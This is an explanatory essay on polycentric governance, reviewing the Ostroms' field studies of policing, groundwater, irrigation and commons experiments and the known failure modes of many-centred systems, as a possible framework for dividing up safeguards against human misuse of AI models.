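# Polycentric governance as a framework for distributing AI risk controls

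## What is polycentric governance, and which AI risks is it meant to control?

Polycentric governance is rule by several formally independent centres of authority that overlap and take one another into account. A centre is any body that can set or apply rules within some domain, such as a state, city, regulator, firm or trade association. The idea grew out of the study of American cities, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists at Indiana University, turned it into a general theory of how people manage shared problems. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose using it to divide up the work of keeping AI from people who would do harm with it.

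The founding text on polycentric governance is *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961). Large American urban regions then had many counties, cities and special districts (bodies with a single job, such as supplying water) with overlapping territories and duties, but no single government. Reformers commonly complained that this was "organized chaos" and wanted to merge these bodies into one metropolitan government. The paper argues that nobody had yet studied the arrangement closely enough to condemn it, and gives it the more neutral name "polycentric", which connotes "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

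That is only the first half of the definition. Formal independence is a matter of legal standing, and anyone can read it off charters and statutes. Whether the centres also function as a system is, the authors wrote, "an empirical question in particular cases". Centres may compete with an eye on what the others are doing. They may sign contracts and start joint ventures, or take their quarrels to someone able to settle them. To the extent that they do such things, their behaviour becomes coherent and predictable, and they deserve the name of a system. Counting the bodies involved therefore settles very little. (The wording on quarrels has a small history of its own. The 1961 text has "central mechanisms" for resolving conflicts, and a later reprint has "mediating mechanisms". How much of a centre a many-centred system needs is still a live question.)

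### Policing in Los Angeles County

When Lakewood, a suburb of Los Angeles, became a city in 1954, it bought its municipal services by contract, and other new cities followed its example. Los Angeles County priced police work as a standard package of one patrol car on continuous duty with supporting services. A city could buy this package, negotiate for more than the county's usual level of service, or run its own force. For jobs like street sweeping, it could hire a private firm. Ostrom and colleagues report that pressure from these customers led the county to change how it ran its police, fire and library services. A grand jury also examined the county's accounts, which helped stop officials from using welfare money to subsidise the services they sold.

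If the cities merged under one metropolitan government with a single police department, the result would be monocentric governance, in which one centre has final authority over the whole problem. If that government then opened a Lakewood precinct and let the captain there plan the patrols, it would be decentralising, because headquarters would have granted the captain's discretion and could withdraw it. The city of Lakewood did not get its authority from the county in this way. Residents ordinarily created a new city in California by petition and vote, and the county served Lakewood as a supplier without being its superior.

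Finally, independent cities without contracts, price comparisons or courts are simply fragmented, as happened with the region's smog. Pasadena suffered badly from it, but no single city could control it because the weather carried it across city boundaries. A city that imposed costly rules on its own factories put them at a disadvantage against competitors next door, so each city could excuse its inaction by pointing to the others. Local governments set up county-wide pollution districts, but these also proved inadequate, and the state of California took on more and more of the work.

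Fragmented cities and polycentric cities look the same on paper. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, advise anyone looking at a complicated set of organisations to ask whether it is polycentric governance or a "fragmented and uncoordinated, polycentric mess", and they treat the two as ends of a spectrum. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, makes a similar distinction in stages. A system is fragmented if it has many centres with overlapping jurisdictions, and "proto-polycentric" if those centres also adjust to one another. He calls it fully polycentric only if that adjustment produces an overarching order and services are supplied efficiently at every scale.

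In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom conceded that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected, in their 1961 article, the general system of rules within which independent bodies adjust to one another. He took this point from Michael Polanyi, who, as far as Ostrom knew, had first used the word "polycentricity". Lakewood could buy patrol cars because state law let a city incorporate and courts would enforce a contract, so the city was still subject to law even though it was independent of the county. Ostrom did rule out a single office with a final monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the rules. But he accepted that a mostly monocentric system can have polycentric parts, and the reverse.

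The same paper restates three conditions under which many centres should be expected to perform efficiently. The units must match the scale of the problems they handle, have ways to cooperate when cooperation benefits them, and have some further arrangement for resolving conflicts among them. Pasadena did not match the scale of its smog problem. Groundwater management in southern California came closer to meeting all three conditions, since water suppliers who pumped from the same basin took their conflicting claims to the state courts, and cities later negotiated a joint district to import water from the Colorado River.

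The theory is more modest than its reputation suggests. Ostrom and colleagues said that nobody can judge in advance whether many centres or one will do better. They thought a single large government, which they called Gargantua, was well suited to running harbours, airports and mass transit, but doubted that it would mend a sidewalk in under two years. Some later work has been less careful. A commentary from UC Davis objects that if everything is polycentric, and polycentric is always the right approach, then nothing is left to compare it with. *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance*, a paper from the Ostroms' own research workshop at Indiana, describes rigorous studies of its causes or effects as "few and far between" sixty years on. Applying the theory to a new area therefore requires checking what the field studies covered, which depends a good deal on what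 people were trying to govern.

### Four types of goods

Economists had long divided goods into private and public. In *Public Goods and Public Choices* (1977), Vincent and Elinor Ostrom replaced these two categories with four, based on whether one person's use of a good leaves less for others and how hard it is to keep people from using it.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves others' supply intact |
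|---|---|---|
| **Keeping people out is hard** | Common-pool resources: groundwater, fish in the ocean, crude oil in an underground pool | Public goods: peace and security, national defence, mosquito control |
| **Keeping people out is easy** | Private goods: bread, shoes, haircuts | Toll goods: theatres, toll roads, cable television |

Groundwater is a common-pool resource: water that one person pumps is unavailable to others, and it is hard to stop anyone who owns land above the basin from drilling. Security is also hard to restrict, since a safe town protects every resident whether or not they paid for it, but one resident's safety takes nothing from another's.

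Policing is harder to classify because the patrol car and the safety it produces are different goods. Lakewood could buy the car by the unit, but it could not sell the resulting safety to some households and withhold it from others. The supply of protection is also limited. The Ostroms observe that fire protection deteriorates when calls exceed what the service can handle, and the same must be true of policing. For reasons like these, they treated both dimensions of the table as matters of degree.

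Among goods that are hard to exclude people from, people take too much from common-pool resources and contribute too little to public goods. Although the Ostroms are known for championing self-government, they argued that it takes compulsion to fund a public good in a large group. A small group can keep track of who has contributed and shame those who haven't. In a large group, strictly voluntary contributions will fall short, so somebody needs the power to tax people or otherwise make them pay.

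### AI providers, safeguards and misuse

A provider is an organisation that gives others access to an AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers, and so is a small company that rents out a model somebody else built. A provider that runs the model on its own computers receives every request. It can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or close the customer's account.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but cannot then monitor what people do with their copies or recall them. A skilled user can also retrain a copy to stop refusing. In the terms used in 1961, the events that need controlling have spilled over the boundary of the unit that might have controlled them, as the smog did in Pasadena.

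Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The term excludes accidents and cases where an AI system does damage nobody asked for. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Safeguards include the provider's refusals and account closures, as well as checks outside the AI industry, such as a DNA synthesis company screening its customers' orders.

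The table puts protection from misuse in the same category as security. If one AI provider stops someone from poisoning a water supply, the people who would have drunk the water benefit, including those who have never heard of the provider and those who work for its competitors. The provider pays for the safeguard but gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Routine misuse and rare, high-consequence misuse

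Most misuse of AI is routine. Every day, scammers use models to write thousands of plausible emails from a bank or to imitate the voice of someone's grandson. Victims complain, banks add up the losses, and providers see the same tricks repeatedly. A safeguard that fails can be improved within days, and the next month's complaints will give some idea of whether the change worked.

Rare, high-consequence misuse may never have occurred but could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The standard example is a person who gets a model's help to make a biological or chemical weapon. The line between the two kinds of misuse isn't always sharp. Computer intrusion, for example, ranges from petty theft to an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals, and the early steps may look identical. But the extremes differ in ways that matter to the theory.

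Ostrom and colleagues proposed measuring what a fire service produces as the losses a town would expect with no fire protection minus the losses it actually suffers. They added that no sensible town tries to bring its losses to zero, because preventing the last few fires would cost far more than the damage they cause. This approach works fairly well for fraud, where one can estimate the losses, track them and decide how much is tolerable. For mass-casualty weapons, there is no record from which to estimate the losses expected without safeguards. Actual losses are also a poor measure, because in most years they are zero whether a provider has excellent safeguards or none. Hardly anyone would name a tolerable number of such attacks.

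Rarity alone does not defeat the theory. The 1961 article describes agreements between neighbouring cities to help each other fight major fires. These were easier to reach than many other agreements because such fires are unpredictable, so each city considers itself equally exposed. Major fires differ from AI risks in two ways, though. Fire brigades get plenty of practice on small fires. Fires are also not aimed at the town with the worst brigade, whereas a person planning an attack can try several AI providers and choose the most careless.

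Elinor Ostrom's *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) extended the theory to a global problem, climate change. She argued that a city or household that cuts its emissions does some good whatever others do, often saves money or improves its own air, and lets others learn from its trials and errors. These many small efforts add up. It is much less clear that AI safeguards add up in this way, since some kinds of protection are only as good as the weakest contribution. Trial and error is also more dangerous when a single error could kill thousands of people.

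Blomquist and Schröder discuss a version of this difficulty in polycentric governance, where even a slight deviation in some tasks may be disastrous. Drinking water, for example, has to be treated the same way every time, and engineers should change the process only after extensive testing. The people who manage the level of the lake that supplies the water have room to experiment. Blomquist and Schröder suggest that it may make sense to give the task that requires consistency to one centre and the flexible ones to others. The general theory can't determine whether any part of controlling AI misuse is more like treating drinking water than managing the lake.

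The Ostroms built their case on problems that were frequent, visible and mostly local, and it persuaded many people, largely because of the field studies they and their colleagues later carried out. Routine misuse of AI shares the first two properties, and it is at least reasonable to presume that many centres can handle it. Does the theory also hold for deliberate misuse that may never have happened before, and where a single occurrence might be enough to do the harm?

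## What evidence shows many centres managing shared problems well?

The case for polycentric governance rests largely on fieldwork that Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began in the 1960s and continued for about fifty years. They investigated whether several centres can do a job at least as well as one, and whether people who share a resource can govern it without an outside authority imposing the rules. These two claims are easy to confuse. A farmers' association in charge of one canal is good evidence for the second claim but not the first, because it is a single centre.

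### Groundwater in Los Angeles County

West Basin is a body of groundwater beside the Pacific coast. By the 1940s, water companies, cities and oil companies had pumped so much from it that seawater was moving inland and spoiling the supply. Each gained from its own pumping but shared the damage with the others. Elinor Ostrom traced their response from 1945 onward in her doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965).

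The producers first formed an association to discuss the problem. They then created a municipal water district to import water, and went to court to ration the groundwater, with each producer cutting back by the same proportion. Fresh water injected near the shore raises the pressure underground and can hold back the sea, so they next arranged to test such a barrier along one mile of coast. Finally, they designed a replenishment district to manage the basin, and several public agencies agreed on a plan for using groundwater and imported water together.

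No single body ran all of this. Ostrom judged that the programme had met its physical objectives and secured the agreements it needed, but she called it "non-optimum" in economic terms because producers still had no reason to take full account of the costs they imposed on others.

One basin is not enough to show that a single agency would have done worse. William Blomquist, a student of Ostrom's, later examined eight basins in southern California. Users in seven of them relied on the courts to define pumping rights, while a special district created by the legislature regulated pumping in the eighth. Favourable state law did not guarantee success. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) included some other Californian basins in her chapter on failures.

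### Police in similar neighbourhoods

In the 1960s and 1970s, national commissions wanted to close many of America's small police departments. Some proposals would have cut the number of agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 percent, and others would have set a minimum size of 10 to 50 officers. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker pointed out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (1976) that none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence.

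Elinor Ostrom's group compared police service in similar neighbourhoods, some served by a large city department and others by a small local one, on several measures. They did this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The researchers found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

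The most surprising result comes from Chicago. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared police services in five similar black neighbourhoods, some in the city and the others in two suburbs, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights. East Chicago Heights had five full-time and four part-time officers, and Phoenix had seven full-time and 13 part-time. A presidential task force had singled out both forces for relying on part-timers. According to Ostrom's *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, the suburban forces performed at least as well as the Chicago police, even though the city spent 14 times as much per resident on policing its neighbourhoods.

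The study covered only five neighbourhoods in one metropolitan area, and Ostrom and Whitaker advised caution in applying the findings elsewhere. They wanted to know what would happen if a big city handed policing over to its neighbourhoods. No city had tried that, so they studied independent suburbs instead.

Across 29 agencies in the St. Louis area, researchers found no positive relationship between entry training and several measures of performance, although reformers had assumed that small forces performed badly because their officers had less training. In Nashville, Bruce Rogers and C. McCurdy Lipsey surveyed residents of Berry Hill, a small town with its own police, and of neighbouring Woodbine, which formally relied on the metropolitan force alone. In Woodbine, 15 percent of respondents thought that Berry Hill's police had some responsibility for their area. Rogers and Lipsey went out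 on patrol to see why, and found that Berry Hill's officers routinely drove into the adjoining area and sometimes answered calls there. The metropolitan force was thinly spread, and all its patrols left the streets for roll call three times a day.

To find out whether many departments get in each other's way, which comparing neighbourhoods does not settle, Ostrom and her colleagues surveyed 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states. They sampled these from 200 areas that had fewer than 1.5 million people and did not cross a state line. The population limit excluded the biggest urban regions, such as Chicago and Los Angeles. The survey found 1,454 agencies that provided patrol, traffic control or criminal investigation. The median agency that provided patrol had 10 sworn officers.

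Where several agencies covered the same ground, they had usually divided the work. A town's police might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight and leave the rest of the night to the county sheriff. State police often patrolled the freeways, and local police stayed off them. Agencies investigating crimes in the same place coordinated their plans. After accounting for these arrangements, Ostrom and colleagues found very little duplication. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own territory. Half of those that did both had no formal agreement to do so.

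Small departments also had a larger share of their officers on patrol. At ten in the evening, the median department with 5 to 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of them on patrol, while the median department with more than 150 officers had about an eighth. But Ostrom (1977) warned in *Policing Metropolitan America* against taking this as proof that small departments protect people better, because the effect of putting more officers on patrol had not yet been demonstrated.

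### Many patrols, few laboratories

Small police departments could concentrate on patrol because other agencies supplied most of the support services they needed. Only 83 crime laboratories served all 80 metropolitan areas, and state agencies ran nearly half of the laboratories. A laboratory needs expensive equipment, and a town with ten officers is unlikely to collect enough evidence to keep one in regular use.

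Elinor Ostrom and Roger Parks later analysed the technical efficiency of police departments, or how much output they get from given inputs. The most efficient departments got more from their resources in areas with many producers of direct services, such as patrol, than in areas with few. But efficiency was higher where few producers supplied indirect services, such as laboratory analysis and radio communication.

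The full finding favours many centres for work that depends on knowing a neighbourhood and few for work that depends on costly shared equipment. People often leave out the second half, as Ostrom herself did in her 2010 article on climate change, and the first half alone reads like an argument for small units everywhere. Departments did not always divide the work this way on their own. They generally left laboratory work to others, but many ran their own radio systems, even though areas with fewer radio producers tended to be more efficient.

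Many American departments later adopted community policing, in which officers work closely with neighbourhood residents, and supporters could point to Ostrom's findings. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) describes subsequent research suggesting that it has been generally ineffective and often hard to sustain, and attributes this to the strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. This suggests that governments can't easily copy what worked in small forces. It doesn't overturn the earlier comparisons, since a programme inside a big-city department differs from an independent town force.

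### Irrigation in Nepal

Farmers in Nepal built, own and maintain some irrigation systems, while government agencies built and manage others. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues assembled a database of both kinds from existing case studies, then made several trips to check the data and add new cases.

Wai Fung Lam used the database to compare the systems on their physical condition, the amount of water reaching farmers at the tail end, and agricultural productivity. Tail-end supply is a useful measure because farmers upstream can take water first. After controlling for environmental differences, Lam found that the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures. A later analysis of 229 systems confirmed that the farmers' systems performed better.

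The farmers met every year, and informally in between. They made their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers. Still, nobody had assigned canals to farmers or officials at random, so some of the gap may come from differences that the controls missed. The comparison is also between two ways of running a single system, so it supports self-government more directly than having many centres that adjust to one another.

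### Commons games in the laboratory

To isolate causes that are tangled together in the field, Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker designed a game for eight players. In each round, every player has *e* tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource. A token in the safe investment pays a fixed amount, *w*. The shared resource produces a total return *F*, which depends on *X*, the number of tokens that all the players have put into it. Each player receives a share of *F* in proportion to his or her own contribution, *x*ᵢ, so a player's earnings are:

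$$u_i = w(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{X}F(X)$$

In the standard version, *w* is 5 cents and *F*(*X*) is 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents. Each token in the shared resource pays 23 − 0.25*X* cents, which falls as more tokens go in. The group does best with 36 tokens in the resource, when each pays 14 cents. But any player can then earn more by adding tokens, because most of the loss falls on the other seven. The incentive to add more disappears only at the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Each player then puts in eight tokens, making 64 in all, and each token pays 7 cents. The group's gain over leaving everything in the safe investment drops from 324 cents to 128.

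Players who could not communicate did even worse than this at first, putting in more than 64 tokens. In other sessions, the researchers let players talk face to face after ten rounds and then return to their terminals to decide in private. Joint earnings rose sharply, although standard theory predicts that talk will change nothing because nobody can enforce a promise. Players saw only the group's total, but when it was higher than agreed, they scolded the unknown cheat.

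Punishment without discussion was less successful. When players could pay to fine someone else, they did so so often that the cost outweighed the benefit, and some of the fines looked like revenge. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own penalties did best, earning 90 percent of the possible maximum after fines.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who depended on local resources. In five villages, the participants could talk. In five others, the researchers limited time in the forest to the level best for the group, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk. That inspection rate is realistic for poor rural areas, but it means the game tested only weak enforcement, and a stricter regulator might have done better.

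The experiments also showed that cooperation broke down, roughly as the pessimistic theory predicted, when players did not know one another's reputations and could not communicate.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources to find the few that recorded enough detail about the users and their rules. She hoped to learn which rules led to success, but gave up because they varied too much from place to place. There were 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource. She then looked for broader features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked, and Ostrom presented eight of them in *Governing the Commons* as "design principles":

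1. Clear boundaries: people know who may use the resource and where it ends. In West Basin, the court case established who could pump groundwater and how much.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a household could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter.
3. Collective choice: most of the people affected can help change the rules. Nepalese farmers do this at their annual meetings.
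4. Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey rotate through assigned spots, so anyone who finds another boat in his place knows at once who has broken the rules.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders. Japanese villages with common land used small fines for minor offences and kept ostracism for the worst offenders.
6. Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. Farmers around Valencia take disputes over water to a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral.
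7. Official recognition of the users' right to make rules. Californian courts gave legal force to the pumping limits that West Basin's producers had negotiated.
8. Nested enterprises: a large system has several layers, with small units inside larger ones. In the Philippines, nine irrigation associations formed a federation to maintain a dam they all depended on.

The farmers and fishers did not necessarily have these principles in mind, and Ostrom later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a less confusing name. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies that had assessed the principles, and about two-thirds supported them. This is reasonable support for the principles as a summary of what lasting institutions have in common, but weaker evidence that a new institution designed around them will last.

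### Why these arrangements might work

Much of Ostrom's explanation concerns information. Fishers learn over years to recognise signs of where the fish will be, and a distant official would struggle to write that knowledge into a rule. She also argued that small and medium-sized cities are better than large ones at tracking how services perform and what they cost.

Users are also well placed to watch each other. In a study of 178 forest user groups, forests with more monitoring tended to be denser, even after the researchers accounted for how organised the groups were and how much they depended on the forest. Official protection seemed to matter less. Tanya Hayes compared 76 officially protected forests with 87 others and found no statistically significant difference in density.

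People in metropolitan areas have other ways to put pressure on a poor service. Dissatisfied residents can move to another town, and a town can stop buying from a supplier, as Lakewood could with Los Angeles County. A neighbourhood inside a large city cannot switch suppliers. Moving and switching suppliers both depend on being able to tell good service from bad. A city can see whether a patrol car turns up, but it would have more trouble judging a service whose value appears only in an emergency that has never happened.

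Finally, people who deal with each other repeatedly can build trust. They gain reputations, cooperate with those who cooperate, and accept short-term losses because they believe most others are doing the same. The laboratory games support this part of the explanation best, because the researchers could change whether people talked while keeping the payoffs the same.

### The extension to climate change

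Most of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized groups, but in 2010 Elinor Ostrom turned to climate change, a problem shared by the whole world. She challenged the conventional prediction that nobody would cut emissions without an external authority to compel them, citing the mayors of 1,026 American cities who had pledged reductions, ten north-eastern states that had set up a carbon market, and the European Union's emissions trading scheme. She acknowledged that all these efforts had not yet produced a major reduction in global emissions. It is also harder to measure how much a mayor's pledge reduces emissions than to count the pledges.

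Ostrom then discussed the five problems critics raised most often. One is leakage, which occurs when a restriction in one place moves the damage to another. A factory may shift production to a country with weaker rules, or limits on logging may raise timber prices and encourage people to clear forests elsewhere. Inconsistent policies are a related problem, because a cleaner technology may meet the rules in too few places to be worth a company's investment.

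The third problem is poor certification. Carbon markets rely on consultants to confirm that projects cut emissions, but a review of 93 projects found that most of the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, failed to follow instructions and spent only a few hours on each case. The fourth is gaming. Some refrigerant manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product gas, as from selling refrigerants. That gave them a reason to make more of the gas in order to destroy it. The fifth is free riding, where some governments and firms let others bear the cost.

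These problems don't all count equally against having many centres. Ostrom's examples of poor certification and gaming come from the Clean Development Mechanism, which was part of the Kyoto Protocol, so a global treaty did not prevent them. She also expected some free riding under any future treaty. Leakage between locations is a stronger objection because it depends directly on rules being strict in one place and lax in another.

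Ostrom wrote that self-organised polycentric systems are "not a panacea" and that the world still needed an international treaty. She argued for acting at many levels in the meantime, because doing nothing until governments agreed would leave everyone facing the greatest risk.

### What the researchers could observe

The outcomes in these studies occurred often. Police patrol every night, crops come in every season, and a laboratory group plays many rounds in an afternoon. Researchers could compare arrangements, and the people involved could see whether a change had helped and learn from experiments elsewhere.

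The users were identifiable too. A groundwater producer has a well in a fixed place, and a farmer who takes too much water has neighbours downstream. Even in the laboratory games, where players were anonymous, anyone who cheated was one of eight people in the room. Most mistakes were also recoverable. If a rationing rule worked badly, the producers could revise it before they lost the basin, and in the games a bad round cost each player a few cents.

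People who broke the rules on shared resources generally wanted more water, fish or timber for themselves. They did not want to destroy the resource, and its collapse would have hurt them too. Policing is the closest case to AI misuse, because some of the people police deal with do intend harm. But the police studies assessed everyday service, using measures such as costs, residents' experiences and the number of officers on patrol. These measures do not show whether a department could stop a mass-casualty attack.

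## When do polycentric systems fail?

Polycentric systems can also manage shared problems badly, and researchers who find the theory attractive have documented many failures. Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby, who study fisheries and other natural resources, searched the literature for what scholars think such a system needs. In *Governing Complexity*, Carlisle (2018) lists the two attributes they found that make a system polycentric and the seven "enabling conditions" that help it function.

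The attributes restate the 1961 definition, which describes overlapping centres with some autonomy that take one another into account. Carlisle judges autonomy by how much freedom a body has in practice, because a national government can give a local body formal independence and still control it through grants and reporting requirements. How much freedom a centre needs is an open question. A centre must also make rules, as the "harbor gangs" of Maine do. These are groups of lobster fishers who make and enforce their own unwritten rules. A charity that only gave them scientific advice would not count as a centre, however much they listened to it.

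A polycentric system can have both attributes and still achieve little. Carlisle and Gruby therefore collected the conditions that might produce three benefits scholars often claim for polycentric governance: the system adapts well to change, its rules fit the problem closely, and having several bodies do the same job protects against failure.

Carlisle and Gruby synthesized the list from other people's research. They could not say which conditions are necessary and which merely help, and they did not claim that the model applies beyond natural resources. For AI, the list is most useful as a catalogue of known ways that polycentric systems fail.

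### What goes wrong without each condition

The centres need to use different rules. Even independent bodies may all settle on the same policy and then fail together. Carlisle quotes an example from Elinor Ostrom about a coast with several separate fisheries, where any new policy has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, the chance of failure everywhere is also 1 in 10. If three independent authorities each choose their own rules, the chance that all three fail at once is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000.

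That calculation assumes the failures are independent. If the authorities copy one another, or trust the same mistaken survey of fish stocks, the risk rises towards 1 in 10. The calculation also covers only the case where all three fail. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (9/10)³, about 27 percent, which is much higher than the single agency's 10 percent. Most coastal communities would accept this, because two healthy fisheries remain when the third collapses. But if one failure were enough to do all the damage, three authorities would be much worse than a single agency.

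Centres should also exist at different levels and across political boundaries. Local people notice changes quickly and can write rules that suit local habits, but they often lack the authority to deal with anything that crosses their borders. In Maine's lobster fishery, harbor gangs control who may fish, while state law protects the breeding stock. Only state regulators had the authority to step in when local failures threatened the lobsters, and they have done so.

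A related condition is that the centres' combined authority should extend as far as the problem does. Pasadena's authority alone did not extend far enough to cover its smog. If the existing centres leave a gap, a new body can fill it.

A polycentric system's general rules have to apply to everyone in it. They limit what each centre may do, and they should also let new bodies join. If new bodies can't join, the system has to face a sudden change with the organisations it already has, even when they plainly can't cope.

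Centres that do not exchange information cannot learn from each other's mistakes. Carlisle and Gruby therefore want regular links between them, such as a forum where officials from different levels meet. Informal contacts may be enough in a small place, but relying on them in a larger one can lead to ad hoc decisions and groups of people who already agree.

Polycentric systems can also fail when nobody is clearly accountable for poor results. Evan Lieberman studied infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Overlap provided insurance in Ostrom's fisheries, but here it gave officials an excuse. Each body had a strong incentive to leave the work to the others, and citizens could not tell whom to blame.

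The remaining condition is that the parties have more than one way to resolve conflicts. In China's Pearl River basin, da Silveira and Richards found few incentives to cooperate and intense competition for resources, which left the system less able to adapt. A court or a higher level of government can impose a settlement, but this is often slow and expensive, and it tends to centralize control. Mediation and arbitration give the parties other options.

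Carlisle and Gruby applied their model to the Northern Reef fishery in Palau. The two states that share the reef have about 316 and 70 residents, but the bodies that govern fishing there range from local to global. Communities once ran the fishery, but higher levels of government later took on a role at the expense of local autonomy and traditional leaders. The system became more polycentric but did not work better. Carlisle, who interviewed 103 people in Palau for this and a related study, found that it lacked some of the enabling conditions and did not fully deliver the benefits that the theory predicts.

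### How a working system decays

A system that meets these conditions at first may later stop meeting them. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel et al., 2023) describes several ways in which a system's ordinary operation can gradually weaken it. McGinnis co-authored the paper, and part of its account draws on his earlier work.

Polycentric systems can fail without anyone breaking the rules. One of the theory's main attractions is that people are free to set up new centres when the old ones serve them badly, but a rich organisation can use the same freedom to create a forum, procedure or rule that favours it. Taking part also requires time and money. A large company or ministry can send someone to every meeting, but a village association probably can't.

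As governing bodies multiply, there are more opportunities to block a decision, and a few holdouts can stop everyone else. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. The arrangement may eventually become so complicated that people stop experimenting and leave things as they are, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This outcome isn't inevitable, since some researchers found that taking part can become less burdensome as participants get used to working together.

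Centres can also harm each other unintentionally. UC Davis' commentary on polycentric theory uses the term "negative institutional externalities" for cases where a decision in one forum worsens results in another. A water board, for example, might keep a reservoir full for farmers and leave too little water in the river for the fish that another agency is trying to protect.

The best-known case of decline is Australia's Great Barrier Reef. According to a summary by SESYNC, an American centre for research on people and the environment, Tiffany Morrison and her co-authors regarded the reef's polycentric structure of about 2005 as optimal and wanted to know why that structure had since deteriorated. At a workshop, 18 researchers drew diagrams linking the participants, the forums where they made decisions and the issues at stake. For a long time the main forum was a group of government ministers.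 UNESCO's World Heritage Committee then became a second. Morrison and her co-authors think participants moved to the UNESCO forum without keeping their links to the old one and to each other.

They call the result an "Institutional Complexity Trap". Coordination takes more effort, participants tire, vested interests become entrenched and policy stalls. But warming seas were also bleaching the coral, and no body responsible for the reef could have stopped that. Any form of government would have struggled, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from having a second forum.

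SESYNC contrasts the reef with the Papahānaumokuākea Marine National Monument in Hawaii, which researchers consider a relative success. It too involves many parties, including federal and state government, indigenous people, scientists and environmental groups. The researchers stress rules that respect the values of the people affected, and ways to settle conflicts and learn together.

Power affects what the centres learn as well as what they decide. Adger, Brown and Tompkins, whose work Carlisle cites, found that strong participants can dominate the links between levels and skew the flow of information in their own favour. This is a problem for the polycentric model, in which those links are supposed to spread lessons. If one participant supplies most of the facts in a forum, everyone may end up confident in the same mistaken view.

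The balance of power in a polycentric system also changes over time. Thiel, Pacheco-Vega and Baldwin (2019) include shifts in participants' power among the internal causes of change in polycentric governance, and new technology among the external ones. An arrangement among equals may therefore need revising once one of them becomes more powerful than the others.

### What the studies have found

Baldwin and colleagues collected 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020 and analysed 112 of them closely. About half assessed how well polycentric governance performed. Many researchers found that it helped people use resources sustainably or adapt to change, although the improvement was often partial or depended on good coordination. Others found it ineffective or harmful. In the global South, a significant number found that reforms made in the name of polycentric governance could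 weaken the authority of local resource users. A few studies of European water management found that wider participation made decisions more legitimate but slower and more costly.

The review also counted the studies that reported particular faults:

| Fault | Studies reporting it | Findings on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| High costs of coordination | At least 12 | Costs can fall when officials' technical expertise and users' local knowledge come together |
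| Weak accountability | At least 8 | It depends on how new bodies fit into existing government |
| Exclusion of marginalised groups | At least 7 | None noted |
| Manipulation by powerful participants | At least 4 | At least 2 studies suggested that many centres can help align interests and avoid capture |
| Harm spreading between forums | At least 2 | None noted |

These numbers count the studies that reported each fault and are not failure rates. Researchers chose cases that interested them and reported the features they were looking for, so a fault reported in two studies may be more common than one reported in twelve. The evidence for the benefits is similar. Nearly a dozen studies found that polycentric governance created opportunities for experimentation and learning, but at least five warned that experimentation does not happen automatically.

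Comparisons between systems are more informative. Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper studied resource governance in several countries and, according to Baldwin and colleagues, found that systems with dispersed authority and effective coordination coped better with climate-related problems. The Pearl River is a contrasting case, where authority was dispersed but coordination was poor. These results suggest that adding centres of authority does little good unless they are coordinated.

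How well polycentric governance works also depends on the type of problem, so success with one type is weak evidence that it will succeed with another. Sandström and co-authors found that it worked well where policies at different levels of government contradicted each other, but less well where a problem crossed jurisdictions at the same level. Villamayor-Tomas compared water and energy and found that polycentric governance adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices.

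The largest gap in this literature is the lack of long-term evidence. Most of the studies covered two years or less, which is too short to show whether a system learns, recovers from shocks or slowly decays. Only 33 stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. For a small but significant number, Baldwin and colleagues could not tell what method the researchers had used.

One exception is a long-term comparison of lobster fisheries by Barnett and Anderies. In Maine, fishers could change the rules after seeing how they worked. In Nova Scotia, this feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined over time. Two fisheries can't establish a general law, but a two-year study could easily have missed this difference.

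### Do central systems have the same faults?

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that critics compare it with an idealised central authority. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern noted that some resources collapsed catastrophically when a central government had sole authority over them. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) used the irrigation and forest studies to challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

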